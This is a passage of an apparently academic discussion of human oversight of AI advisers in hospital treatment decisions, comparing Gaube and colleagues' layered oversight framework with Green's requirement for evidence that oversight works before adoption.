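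Gaube and colleagues accept much of the first criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think better design may solve this problem. Under their framework, an organisation states who oversees the AI, what information those people receive, and how they can intervene. The framework also divides oversight into layers. A radiologist might correct a single report, developers might look for a decline in accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining.

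They also separate three levels of effectiveness. At the lowest level, people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the second, people detect the AI's errors and override them. At the highest, people and AI perform better together than either would alone. A treatment protocol could succeed at the second level and still fail at the third if the clinicians rejected too much good advice.

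The layers suggest that argument records are more useful for finding patterns across many meetings than for proving that one meeting went well. Once the hospital knows how patients fared, reviewers could search hundreds of records for objections that turned out to be right but did not change the decision. They might find that panels usually dismissed warnings from pharmacists, or that the AI kept misreading kidney tests. A single panel could not see such a pattern, and reviewing the records later would mean that clinicians did not have to catch every error during the meeting.

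Green differs most from Gaube and colleagues on what to do when nobody knows whether oversight works. Green says the agency must provide evidence that it works before adopting the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Green's rule is safer for an adviser whose mistakes could kill a patient, but it would lead to more deaths if the adviser would have prevented more than it caused. His evidence came largely from individuals using earlier algorithms, so a well-organised panel might still do better. A hospital that thinks its own panel would do better can test the panel with planted errors before using the adviser for any patients.
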